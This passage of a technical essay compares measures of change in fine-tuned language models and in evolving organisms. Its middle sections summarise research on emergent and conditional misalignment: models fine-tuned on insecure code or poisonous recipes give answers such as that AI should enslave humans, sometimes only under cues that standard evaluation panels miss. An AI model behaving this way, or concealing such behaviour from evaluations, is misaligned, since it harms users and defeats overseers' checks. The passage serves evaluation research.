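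$$d(f,g)=\tilde d\big(\varphi(f),\varphi(g)\big),\qquad \varphi(f)=\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N)\big)$$

If $\tilde d$ is a metric on such lists, $d$ is a metric on functions only if different functions always give different lists. Otherwise $d$ is a *pseudometric*, which meets all the conditions for a metric except that two different objects can be at distance zero. Retzlaff and Stadler give the example of distances between RNA shapes, which can be zero for very different sequences.

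On a finite panel of inputs, output L2, total variation and disagreement are pseudometrics, and all three are zero for models that differ only on other inputs. Disagreement can also be zero for models that give different probabilities on the panel. KL divergence is not a pseudometric because it depends on the order of the two models.

Adding an input to the panel can separate two models that were at distance zero, but no realistic panel can separate all such pairs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. One can draw inputs from a broad distribution instead of a fixed list. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) do this in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* when they penalise unwanted functions during training. This approach covers a larger region of input space, but each measurement still uses a limited number of inputs and will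 often miss rare ones.

### Rare but grave changes

Even when the panel includes the right inputs, an average can hide what happens on them. Suppose that two models, A and B, come from different fine-tuning runs and that every prompt has two possible answers. In model A, the probability of one harmless answer moves from 0.5 to 0.6 on every prompt. Model B is unchanged except on one prompt in a thousand, where the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The KL on such a prompt is

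$$0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.9}+0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.1}\approx 2.22\text{ nats}$$

and the average over all prompts is a thousandth of that.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average KL(old ‖ new), nats | 0.020 | 0.0022 | 9 |
| Average KL(new ‖ old), nats | 0.020 | 0.0038 | 5 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.00089 | 112 |
| Output L2 | 0.14 | 0.040 | 3.6 |
| Disagreement | 0 or 1 | 0.001 | 0 or 1,000 |

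Model A's average KL divergence from its original version is nine times model B's. But over a million prompts, model B gives about 890 more harmful answers than its original version did, while model A gives no additional ones.

Disagreement could rank either model first, because Model A's two answers started out tied and the result depends on which one the software picks. Real models also have ties. In Felicio's experiments, rounding to bfloat16 gave the top two tokens equal scores at a median of 1.16% of positions.

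None of the formulas includes a term for harm. To add one, a researcher can give each input a weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and replace the plain average with $\sum_i w_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance on input $i$. Using a larger share of dangerous prompts in the panel has the same effect. If prompts of the kind that affect model B make up more than about 0.9% of the panel, B has the larger average KL. If they make up 10%, its average is 0.22 nats, eleven times A's. A panel that matches ordinary use is right for estimating how much a typical user will notice, and one with many dangerous prompts is better for testing whether the model has become less safe. Publishing only one average means choosing between these questions, so it is better to report the results for each kind of prompt separately.

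Measuring rare changes also requires much larger panels. A few hundred inputs were generally enough for the distances that Benjamin and colleagues estimated, and a single prompt is enough for model A. But 300 random prompts would have a 74% chance of including none that affect model B, in which case the measured distance would be exactly zero. It takes about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 400,000 to estimate B's average KL with a standard error of 5%.

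### What a panel built around the trained task would miss

In that example, it was clear which prompts to add. *Emergent misalignment* is harder to anticipate, because training on a narrow task changes a model's conduct on questions that seem unrelated to it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. They also asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave *misaligned* answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

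A panel of only coding prompts would have recorded the insecure code, which the training was meant to produce, but none of the other answers. It also could not have given an off-target ratio, which requires measuring change both on the trained task and outside it. The amount of insecure code in the training data is not a reliable guide to the wider change. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same code but added requests for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes, and that model did not become similarly misaligned on their questions.

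The training task can seem even more harmless than coding. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. Testing such a model only on number sequences would give no reason to look for misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

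Much of this research relies on the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used, so it depends heavily on one small panel. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger panel of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and compared each model before and after. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, they recorded the shift as

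$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

which is the rise as a share of the largest possible rise.

For two of the datasets, the average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions was 0.00. Both still changed other behaviour: the insecure-code dataset shifted discrimination by 0.18, and the mathematics dataset shifted deception by 0.31. Deception was already common before training, at rates of 0.46 to 0.70, and at those rates a shift of 0.31 is a rise of 9 to 17 percentage points.

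The small panel's score still correlated with the overall size of the change. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, its rank correlation with the average shift on the large panel was 0.84. The small panel was worse at distinguishing kinds of change. Two fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. The corresponding figure was 0.07 when Domingues and colleagues measured the same model on different random samples of items.

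Some of the measured misalignment may come from details of the experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to apparently minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove a model's misalignment almost at once, but most of this improvement came from the length of the answers in the data. The paper concludes that the behaviour may partly reflect such artefacts and the choice of evaluation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. These findings make it less certain that the model has acquired a stable new character, though the untargeted change is still real for a user who receives a harmful answer. They are also a further reason not to rely on eight questions.

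### Behaviour that appears only in some contexts

A panel can cover the right subjects and still miss a change if its prompts have the wrong wording or format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary eight questions. But when the researchers replaced "road trip" with "fishing trip" in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. Fine-tuning did not change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

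They found the same pattern with insecure code. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they also told the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3%. A misaligned model trained further on up to 10,000 benign examples could also pass the standard tests but still misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

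Someone who knows what a model was trained on can therefore improve the panel by asking about other subjects in the style or vocabulary of the training data. The right cue is much harder to guess without that knowledge. It also helps to look at each question separately. As the share of insecure code in the training data rose, the average rate of misaligned answers with the Python format rose steadily, but the rate on some questions rose and then fell.

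### Sampling noise and long answers

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open-ended question, so researchers usually sample some and grade them. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and used a similar test to discard incoherent answers. The result therefore depends on the grader and on which answers happen to be sampled. If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 attempts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

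Sampling noise can also look like change. Suppose the old and new models are identical and give a harmful answer 10% of the time. If one samples 100 answers from each, the measured rates will differ by 3.4 percentage points on average. A useful check is to compare the old model with itself in the same way and treat the result as the smallest difference the test can detect.

Collecting more answers reduces uncertainty only up to a point. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 27.7%, based on 2,100 answers from three training runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers were independent, the interval would run from about 25.8% to 29.6%. The reported interval is probably wider because answers to similar questions tend to be misaligned together, and the 2,100 answers fall into only 83 groups. If so, adding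 new questions would reduce the uncertainty more than collecting more answers to the same ones. Retraining the model from another random seed can also change the result. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so their confidence intervals don't include this variation.

Researchers can read a model's probabilities directly instead of sampling its answers. As they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model with 32 billion weights, Betley and colleagues tracked the probability it gave to misaligned options in multiple-choice questions. This method can detect a small change before the model gives any misaligned answers, but only in options written in advance.

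For longer texts, researchers often use *teacher forcing*: both models read the same fixed text, and the researchers compare their probabilities for the next token at each position. If the old model wrote the text by sampling from its own probabilities, the KL values across all positions sum, on average, to the KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. An average of 0.001 nats per token therefore comes to 0.5 nats over an answer of 500 tokens.

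Small rates of disagreement add up over a long answer. If the models' top choices differ at 1% of positions, and these disagreements are independent, a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance of containing no change. Felicio found that disagreements cluster, so the true share of unchanged answers is probably higher.

Teacher forcing also doesn't measure what happens after the models first choose different tokens. When they write freely, each model continues from its own token, and the two answers may go on to say the same thing in different words or reach opposite conclusions. Finding out which requires letting both models finish and comparing the whole answers, which again introduces sampling noise and the need for a judge.

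### Does weight distance miss anything?

These difficulties support a serious objection to behavioural distance, that it can miss changes its panel doesn't reveal, while weight distance includes every weight and so misses nothing. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but comparing its weights before and after training would have shown immediately that it had changed.

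The objection is strongest when the weight distance is zero. Two models with the same architecture and identical weights, run in the same way, compute the same function on every input. A finite panel can't establish this, because it leaves some inputs untested. But a change in how a model is run can alter its behaviour while the weight distance stays at zero. For example, one of the methods Felicio tested rounds the intermediate results that a model stores while it reads and writes, which can change the model's choices.

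The distance is almost never zero after training, but a nonzero distance doesn't measure how much the change matters. Fine-tuning the same model on harmless recipes would also alter its weights. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on all 13 datasets by training *adapters*, small sets of additional weights. The adapters were active during testing, but the average rate of misaligned behaviour rose only from 0.135 to 0.137. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapters had less influence because they left part of the model's unusual architecture untouched.

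Those models may also have changed in ways that the 3,202 items did not cover. Adding other kinds of prompts to the panel could test this. Weight distance can't be improved in a similar way, because it already includes every weight.

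## Measuring change in an organism's phenotype

An organism's traits have no common unit, whereas a language model's answers all come with probabilities, so one formula can compare its answers about cookery with its answers about law. Suppose selection makes an animal 2 g heavier and its leg 3 mm longer. The L2 distance between the old and new animal is 3.6 if the leg is measured in millimetres. If it is measured in centimetres, the distance is 2.0, and nearly all of it comes from mass. Behavioural distance therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, as parameter distance does.

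Organisms also differ in which traits they have. O'Keefe (2026) points out in *A Critical Review of Methods for the Quantification of Phenotypic Variation* that one can't plot an insect's wing in a space of measurements designed for bird wings. The measures below compare organisms with the same list of traits.

### Proportions and standard deviations

One way to remove the units is to express a change as a proportion of the starting mean. Another is to divide it by the standard deviation $s$ of the trait among individuals. Both have a traditional unit for rates of evolution. If a trait's mean goes from $\bar x_0$ to $\bar x_1$, then

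$$\text{darwins}=\frac{\ln\bar x_1-\ln\bar x_0}{\text{millions of years}},\qquad \text{haldanes}=\frac{(\bar x_1-\bar x_0)/s}{\text{generations}}$$

A rate of one darwin multiplies the trait by $e$, about 2.72, in a million years. A rate of one haldane shifts it by one standard deviation per generation, though researchers often take logarithms of the trait first. In the following example, a breeding experiment runs for 20 generations over ten years.

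| | Body mass | Limb length |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the mean | 10% | 3% |
| Standard deviation among individuals, as a share of the mean | 20% | 2% |
| Change in standard deviations | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rate in darwins | 9,500 | 3,000 |
| Rate in haldanes | 0.025 | 0.075 |

Mass changed 3.3 times as much as limb length when both changes were measured as proportions, but 0.33 times as much when they were measured in standard deviations. If the breeders were selecting for longer limbs, these are the ratios of off-target to targeted change.

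The darwin and the haldane also measure time differently, in years and generations respectively, so a short-lived species can evolve quickly in darwins but slowly in haldanes. A research proposal on the *Short-term Visitor* page of NESCent, a former US centre for evolutionary research, combines proportional change with time in generations in a unit it calls the lande. It uses generations because the standard equation for evolutionary change makes predictions per generation.

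### What each scale is good for

The standard deviation helps us judge how unusual the new animals would be among the old ones. If both traits follow a bell curve, the average limb after selection is longer than about 93% of the original limbs, while the average mass is greater than only about 69% of the original masses.

However, the standard deviation varies between populations. In a population where the standard deviation of limb length is 6% of the mean instead of 2%, the same 3% lengthening would be a change of 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1.5. Houle, Pélabon and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement and Meaning in Biology*, call such a scale a rubber ruler. This variation explains how the line with the larger change could differ depending on the unit in the Longshanks experiment. The figures for the two Longshanks lines imply a standard deviation of about 2.4% of tibia length for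 one and 2.7% for the other. The second line's change was slightly larger as a percentage but smaller in standard deviations.

Houle and colleagues' main example is *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited differences selection can act on. Biologists often use it to compare how readily traits could evolve. But heritability divides this inherited variation by the total variation, which includes the inherited part and tends to rise with it. An alternative is to divide the inherited variation by the square of the trait's mean. Houle and colleagues report that the two measures are almost uncorrelated across traits, so the choice of scale matters for real data as well as for invented examples. *Standardizing selection strengths to study selection in the wild* also favours scaling by the mean when comparing how strongly selection acts on different traits.

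Mean-scaling has problems too, because it needs a zero that means "none of the trait". A lizard whose preferred body temperature rises from 37°C to 38°C has changed by 2.7% in Celsius, 1.8% in Fahrenheit and 0.3% in kelvin. Mean-scaling also fails when the mean is zero, as it may be for the difference in length between an animal's left and right legs, because one can't divide by it. Bookstein (2016), in *The Inappropriate Symmetries of Multivariate Statistical Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, notes that the coordinates used to describe shape also average zero, so one can't take their logarithms.

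Even when a trait has a true zero, its percentage change depends on whether it is a length, an area or a volume. If an animal grows by 3.2% in every direction without changing shape, its mass rises by 10%. The 10% change in mass and the 3% change in limb length in the table therefore represent almost the same change in overall size. Taking the cube root of mass cuts its percentage change to about a third, which removes the discrepancy. This hardly alters the change in standard deviations, because the variation among individuals also shrinks to about a third. Houle and colleagues observe that biologists studying body size treat lengths, areas and volumes as interchangeable, which makes it especially important to say which one a percentage refers to.

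### Adding up several traits

After removing the units, one can combine the changes in all the traits into a single L2 distance. This gives every trait equal weight, but Huttegger and Mitteroecker (2011), in *Invariance and Meaningfulness in Phenotype spaces*, point out that equal weighting is itself an arbitrary choice. The distance also depends on how many measurements the researcher takes of each part of the body. Measuring the same trait twice has the same effect on the distance as multiplying its change by $\sqrt2$. If the researcher takes 50 measurements of the skull and two of the leg, the distance will mostly reflect change in the skull.

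*Mahalanobis distance* takes account of correlations between traits. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the trait means, and let $S$ be the *covariance matrix*, which contains the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair. Then

$$D=\sqrt{\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta}$$

With one trait, $D$ is the size of the change in standard deviations. With two uncorrelated traits, it is the L2 distance in standard deviations, or 1.58 for the changes in mass and limb length above. If the two traits have a correlation of 0.8, $D$ becomes 1.90. With that same correlation, if mass had risen by the same amount but limb length had fallen by 1.5 standard deviations, $D$ would be 3.21, because heavy animals with short limbs were rare in the original population.

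Changing the units doesn't affect $D$, and nor does replacing the traits by sums or differences of one another. If an invertible matrix $A$ describes the new measurements, then $S$ becomes $ASA^\top$, and

$$(A\Delta)^\top(ASA^\top)^{-1}(A\Delta)=\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta$$

The same kind of rule keeps the Fisher length of a small weight change constant when the coordinates change. The connection with networks is quite close, because if the traits are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix before and after selection, the KL divergence between the two populations is exactly $D^2/2$.

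Mahalanobis distance also partly corrects for repeated measurements. Suppose left and right leg lengths have a correlation of 0.98 and both increase by one standard deviation. Then $D$ is about 1.0, whereas the L2 distance is 1.41. But if the measured changes are 1.1 and 0.9 standard deviations, $D$ rises to 1.42. A small measurement error can therefore look like a large change when traits normally vary together.

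The remaining choice is which population $S$ comes from. It could be the ancestral population, the evolved one, or a group of separate lineages, and each gives a different scale for measuring change.

### How the fungus and beetle experiments chose

Schoustra, Punzalan and colleagues (2012), in *Multivariate Phenotypic Divergence Due to the Fixation of Beneficial Mutations*, measured $S$ across 60 separate lineages of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans*, all descended from one genotype. This ancestor carried a fungicide-resistance mutation that made it grow poorly on the rich medium used in the experiment. The lineages evolved for about 800 generations, with either about 500 or about 50,000 individuals moved to fresh medium at each transfer, and each lineage fixed between one and three beneficial mutations.

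Schoustra and colleagues then measured biomass, the density of cell nuclei, the share of fast-germinating spores and the number of sexual fruiting bodies. The lineages had diverged in all four independent directions that four traits allow. Their Mahalanobis distances from the ancestor had a correlation of 0.26 with their gains in fitness, measured as colony growth over five days. The correlation was statistically significant (P = 0.043), but phenotypic distance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in fitness. Much of the relationship came from one trait, the density of nuclei, which tended to fall as growth improved.

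Because $S$ described the differences among the lineages, the unit of distance grew as the lineages diverged. If every lineage had moved twice as far from the ancestor in the same direction, the variances and covariances would have quadrupled and every value of $D$ would have stayed the same. These distances can be used to tell which lineages diverged more than others, but not whether the mould as a whole had changed a lot.

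Schoustra and colleagues also log-transformed three traits but not biomass. Linear rescaling of traits doesn't change Mahalanobis distances, but taking logarithms can. Houle and colleagues criticise a plant study for calculating Mahalanobis distances from a similar mixture of transformed and untransformed traits, because a different mixture could have changed its results. Schoustra and colleagues repeated one part of their analysis, the comparison of the two population sizes, with mean-scaled data and reached the same conclusions.

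In *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles*, Rêgo, Baur and colleagues (2025) compared evolved lines of beetles with their ancestors. The ancestral populations came from Brazil, California and Yemen and had lived in the laboratory at 29°C for more than 200 generations. From each origin, the researchers bred two lines at 23°C and two at 35°C, making 12 in all. They measured seven traits of the females, including weight, development time, lifetime number of offspring and metabolic rate, after 45 generations in the cold or 60 in the heat.

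They divided each trait by its mean across the ancestors measured at the same temperature, then took the L2 norm of the vector of trait changes per generation. They scaled these rates so that the fastest line had a rate of 1. The average rate was 0.87 for the hot lines and 0.50 for the cold ones, so the hot lines changed about 1.7 times as fast. The hot lines had also evolved for more generations, so their total change was about 2.3 times as large.

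Rêgo and colleagues measured genomic change by how much more or less common each DNA variant became at 475,194 sites that showed signs of selection. By this measure, the hot and cold lines had evolved at similar rates (P = 0.57), so the genomic rates alone would not have revealed the difference in phenotypic change.

Genomic distance was more useful for comparing beetles with a shared history. For each origin, the researchers took the line best adapted to the heat as a reference. They added up its genetic differences from other populations, giving more weight to sites under stronger selection. Among populations of the same origin, this weighted distance had an average correlation of 0.88 with phenotypic distance at 35°C. Among populations of different origins, the correlation was 0.22 and not statistically significant. The comparison involved only a few populations of each origin, but it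 is consistent with using weight distance to compare networks that share a starting point.

Some traits can still dominate the distance after mean-scaling. A 40% rise in the number of offspring adds 16 times as much to a squared distance as a 10% rise in body weight, even if offspring number varies much more among females. The distance also depends on which traits are measured, and Rêgo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure competition among the young, which may have been important for adaptation to cold.

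### Bacteria on foods they did not need

In those experiments, many of the traits probably affected survival and reproduction in the new environment. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* allows a more direct test of untargeted change. In 1988, he founded 12 populations from one ancestral strain and fed them glucose. The ability to grow on other nutrients did not benefit them, so researchers could later test how abilities had changed when selection was not maintaining them.

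Cooper and Lenski (2000), in *The population genetics of ecological specialization in evolving Escherichia coli populations*, tested the bacteria after 20,000 generations, using plates with a different nutrient in each well and a dye that changes colour when the cells respire. The populations had lost many of their unused abilities, and there were two possible explanations. Mutations that improved growth on glucose might have impaired the use of other nutrients, a *trade-off* caused by pleiotropy. Alternatively, unrelated mutations might have damaged genes that the bacteria no longer needed, a process called *mutation accumulation*.

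Some of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates. If mutation accumulation was the main cause of the losses, these "mutators" should have lost more abilities than the others, but Cooper and Lenski found no significant difference. They also found that most of the losses happened early, when beneficial mutations were spreading fastest. Both results favoured trade-offs over mutation accumulation as the main cause.

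Leiby and Marx (2014) came to the opposite conclusion in *Metabolic erosion primarily through mutation accumulation, and not tradeoffs, drives limited evolution of substrate specificity in Escherichia coli*. They directly measured the growth rates of the populations after 50,000 generations. Declines were much less common than the respiration tests had suggested, and growth on several nutrients had improved. The mutators had significantly more declines than the other populations. Their growth recovered somewhat at a lower temperature, as expected if the mutations had made enzymes less stable. Growth was no more likely to decline on nutrients that the cell processes very differently from glucose, where a trade-off might have been expected to have the most effect.

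Growth is better evidence than respiration of whether a bacterium can live on a nutrient, since respiration can change without a matching change in growth. But the mutators in the later study had another 30,000 generations to accumulate damage, so the two results don't rule out trade-offs early in the experiment. The loss of growth on the sugar ribose is a clear early case. Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001), in *Mechanisms causing rapid and parallel losses of ribose catabolism in evolving populations of Escherichia coli B*, found that all 12 populations lost this ability through deletions in the same group of genes. The loss occurred both because these deletions were unusually frequent and because they gave the bacteria a small advantage on glucose, of between 1% and 2%.

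The number of mutations was a poor guide to adaptation. Barrick, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Genome evolution and adaptation in a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli*, sequenced bacteria from one population at several times. Over the first 20,000 generations, 45 mutations accumulated at a nearly constant rate, while fitness gains slowed sharply. The population then evolved a higher mutation rate, and by generation 40,000 the count was 653. Most of the later mutations had the pattern expected of neutral change.

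The link between mutation counts and lost abilities depended on the assay. The mutators had many more mutations than the other populations, but they had significantly more losses only in the growth measurements, not on the respiration plates. A study that used only one of these assays could have concluded either that genome distance predicts side effects or that it doesn't.

### Which comparisons are meaningful

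Researchers can use *measurement theory* to decide which conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the version Houle and colleagues apply to biology, one first asks what the numbers represent, and then which transformations of the numbers would represent that equally well. A conclusion is meaningful if it remains true under all of those transformations.

Lengths and masses have a fixed zero point, so their ratios are meaningful whatever the unit. A limb that is twice as long as another in millimetres is also twice as long in inches. Dates and Celsius temperatures have an arbitrary zero, so one can compare differences but not ratios. For ranks, such as the order of dominance in a group of animals, only the order is meaningful, so averaging them can mislead. Houle and colleagues give an example with three animals in group A, ranked 1, 4 and 5, and two in group B, ranked 2 and 3.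 Group A has the higher average, 3.3 against 2.5. Suppose more animals join the ranking, so that group A's animals now rank 1, 9 and 10 and group B's rank 7 and 8. Group B now has the higher average, 7.5 against 6.7, though the order of the original five hasn't changed.

The same test raises a problem for measurements of bacterial fitness. Lenski's group compares a mutant with a standard strain by dividing one growth rate by the other. Houle and colleagues object that natural selection depends on the difference between the rates, so the ratio shows which strain is fitter but not by how much. In their example, a mutant and a standard strain grow at rates of 0.02 and 0.03 in one environment and 0.01 and 0.02 in another. The difference is 0.01 in both, so the mutant becomes rarer at the same speed. But the ratios are 0.67 and 0.50, which makes the mutation look more harmful in the second environment.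 Houle and colleagues therefore reject the conclusions that Remold and Lenski drew in 2001 about how the effects of mutations vary with temperature and food source.

The objection is convincing for predictions about competition, but less so for measuring a lost ability. A growth rate of zero means no growth, so it makes sense to say that the mutant grows at 67% of the standard rate on one nutrient and 50% on another. Houle and colleagues accept that growth rates have an ecological meaning apart from their role in selection. So for the same bacteria, the difference in growth rates is the right measure of how quickly selection would remove the mutant, and the ratio is a reasonable measure of how much of its growth it has lost.

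Huttegger and Mitteroecker apply the test to several traits at once. They argue that if biology doesn't fix the traits' relative scales or the angles between their axes, one should be free to stretch each axis separately and to tilt the axes. Doing so preserves the ratio between changes in the same direction. If one line's limbs lengthen by 4 mm and another's by 2 mm, the first change is twice the second in any unit of length. But it can alter comparisons between changes in different directions, so one can't say whether an animal's limbs changed more than its metabolism without a reason for weighting the two traits a particular way. It can also alter the angle between two lines' changes. Rêgo and colleagues report an average angle of 39° among the hot beetle lines and 67° among the cold ones, and these figures depend on having scaled each trait by its mean.

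Taking logarithms can change comparisons even within one trait. Growth from 10 to 20 mm and growth from 20 to 30 mm are equal in millimetres, but on a natural-log scale the first is 0.69 and the second is 0.41. Huttegger and Mitteroecker therefore recommend choosing the scale before the analysis, based on whether the biological process adds a constant amount or multiplies by a constant factor.

Bookstein objects more fundamentally that biologists often treat any convenient score from an organism as a number they can average, square and correlate. He finds surprisingly little writing on the foundations of measurement in the study of whole organisms. He would use prior knowledge of growth and mechanics to weight the measurements. That is sensible where such knowledge exists, but untargeted change is often unexpected, so weights based on known mechanisms may be too low for the traits that turn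 out to matter.

It is therefore safer to publish the traits separately, with their units, means before and after, standard deviations, correlations and the number of generations. Readers can then calculate a proportional change, a change measured in standard deviations or a Mahalanobis distance, and see whether a conclusion depends on which measure they use.

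## Separating targeted from untargeted change

A distance between an old and a new system usually includes the change that the breeder or developer wanted. Leaving the selected trait or the trained task out of the calculation gives the size of the untargeted change, but not how much untargeted change to expect for a given gain on the target. For small changes, one equation predicts this for selection and another predicts it for gradient training.

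### How selection on one trait changes another

Russell Lande introduced the equation for selection in 1979 (Hereford et al.). Lande and Arnold's *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983) showed how to estimate the selection it refers to, and Holsinger's *Selection on multiple characters* (2001) goes through the derivation.

Let $z$ be the list of an individual's traits, and let $w$ be its fitness divided by the population average. The *selection differential* $s$ is how much selection shifts the average traits within one generation. Because $w$ averages 1,

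$$s=\mathbb{E}[wz]-\mathbb{E}[z]=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$$

Offspring inherit only part of this shift. Suppose each trait is the sum of an inherited part and an unrelated environmental part. Let $P$ be the covariance matrix of the traits and $G$ the covariance matrix of their inherited parts. The best linear prediction of the inherited parts from the traits then uses the matrix $GP^{-1}$, so the average traits of the next generation change by

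$$\Delta\bar z=GP^{-1}s=G\beta,\qquad \beta=P^{-1}s$$

The *selection gradient* $\beta$ gives the effect of each trait on relative fitness when the other traits stay the same, so it describes the target of selection. If two traits have genetic variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and selection acts only on the first, with a gradient of 0.2, then

$$\Delta\bar z=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

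The second trait has no effect on fitness, but it changes half as much as the first. The genetic covariance could come from pleiotropy or from separate genes that tend to be inherited together. In general, the *direct response* of trait $i$ is $G_{ii}\beta_i$, and its *indirect response* is the sum of $G_{ij}\beta_j$ over all other traits $j$.

The selection differential can mislead about the target. Lande and Arnold analysed 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. The survivors' thoraxes were on average 0.06 standard deviations smaller, but the selection gradient for thorax size was +0.58. A larger thorax therefore seemed to help a bug survive if its other measurements stayed the same. But smaller wings helped even more, and bugs with small wings tended to have a small thorax.

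Researchers can also use the equation in reverse to infer past selection from the difference between two populations. In a study that Holsinger describes, garter snakes from inland California had on average 16.21 more body vertebrae and 9.69 more tail vertebrae than snakes from the coast. If selection caused these differences and $G$ stayed constant, the direct response to selection accounted for 91% of the difference in body vertebrae but only 51% of the difference in tail vertebrae. The rest of the tail difference came from selection on the body.

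### How training on one input changes another output

Suppose that a network takes one training step on input $x$. Let $J(x)$, the *Jacobian*, contain the derivatives of its output on $x$ with respect to the weights, and let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $J(x)^\top g$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\delta=-\eta J(x)^\top g$. The output on another input $x'$ then changes by approximately

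$$J(x')\,\delta=-\eta\,J(x')J(x)^\top g$$

with an error of order $\eta^2$. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives this result for classifiers, with an extra factor that converts the network's raw scores into probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to the first token of a language model's answer.

The overlap of the two Jacobians, $J(x')J(x)^\top$, corresponds to the genetic covariance, and $-\eta g$ corresponds to the selection gradient. In a network with two weights, let $J(x)=(1,\,0)$ and $J(x')=(0.5,\,0.87)$. If $-\eta g=0.2$, the output on $x$ rises by 0.2 and the output on $x'$ by 0.1, as in the two-trait example.

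Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, extend this from one step to a whole training run. They assume that the outputs are a linear function of the weights. If training on task B then changes the outputs on B by $\Delta f_B$ and fits the new data exactly, the outputs on an earlier task A change by

$$\Delta f_A=K_{AB}K_{BB}^{-1}\,\Delta f_B,\qquad K_{AB}=J_AJ_B^\top,\quad K_{BB}=J_BJ_B^\top$$

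This has the same form as $GP^{-1}s$. It is exact if only the network's last layer is trainable and an approximation otherwise. In tests on two image collections, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity above 0.99, so the predicted direction was almost exactly right, but cosine similarity does not measure the size of the change.

The equations for selection and training have a similar form, but $G$ describes how traits vary together among the members of a population, whereas the Jacobian overlap is a property of a single network. Ordinary gradient training has no such population, but one could be made by copying a network many times and adding small, independent random changes to every weight. The covariance of the copies' outputs, which corresponds to $G$, would then be proportional to $JJ^\top$.

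### Where the equations stop working

Both equations describe small changes, and applying them repeatedly can accumulate errors. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a first-order model of this kind on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They changed the weights slightly, replayed the training and recorded how far each protected fact's *margin* moved. The margin is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one, and a fact is forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

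For small nudges, the predicted and measured changes in the margins had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on the predictive model failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one used to check the predictive model. With plain gradient descent, the responses stayed proportional to the nudges throughout the run, but with Adam they stopped being proportional after about ten steps.

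Su and Zhang could still set limits on the risk of forgetting for some facts. Before the test runs, they estimated how much the response coefficients would change during training and compared this with how far each fact's margin was from the danger zone. A limit that ignored the changing coefficients failed on 34 facts across 112 experimental conditions. For all 34, the estimated effect of the changing coefficients was at least as large as the distance to the danger zone. A stricter limit that accounted for those changes held in every condition, but it could not guarantee that facts like these would survive, though most did. They noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results, and their later confirmatory tests included only three such failures.

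Some evidence suggests the overlap is fairly stable during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports this in an example with handwritten digits. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites similar evidence from language models, where the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stayed roughly constant. But Su and Zhang's results suggest rough stability is not enough to predict whether a model will retain a particular fact.

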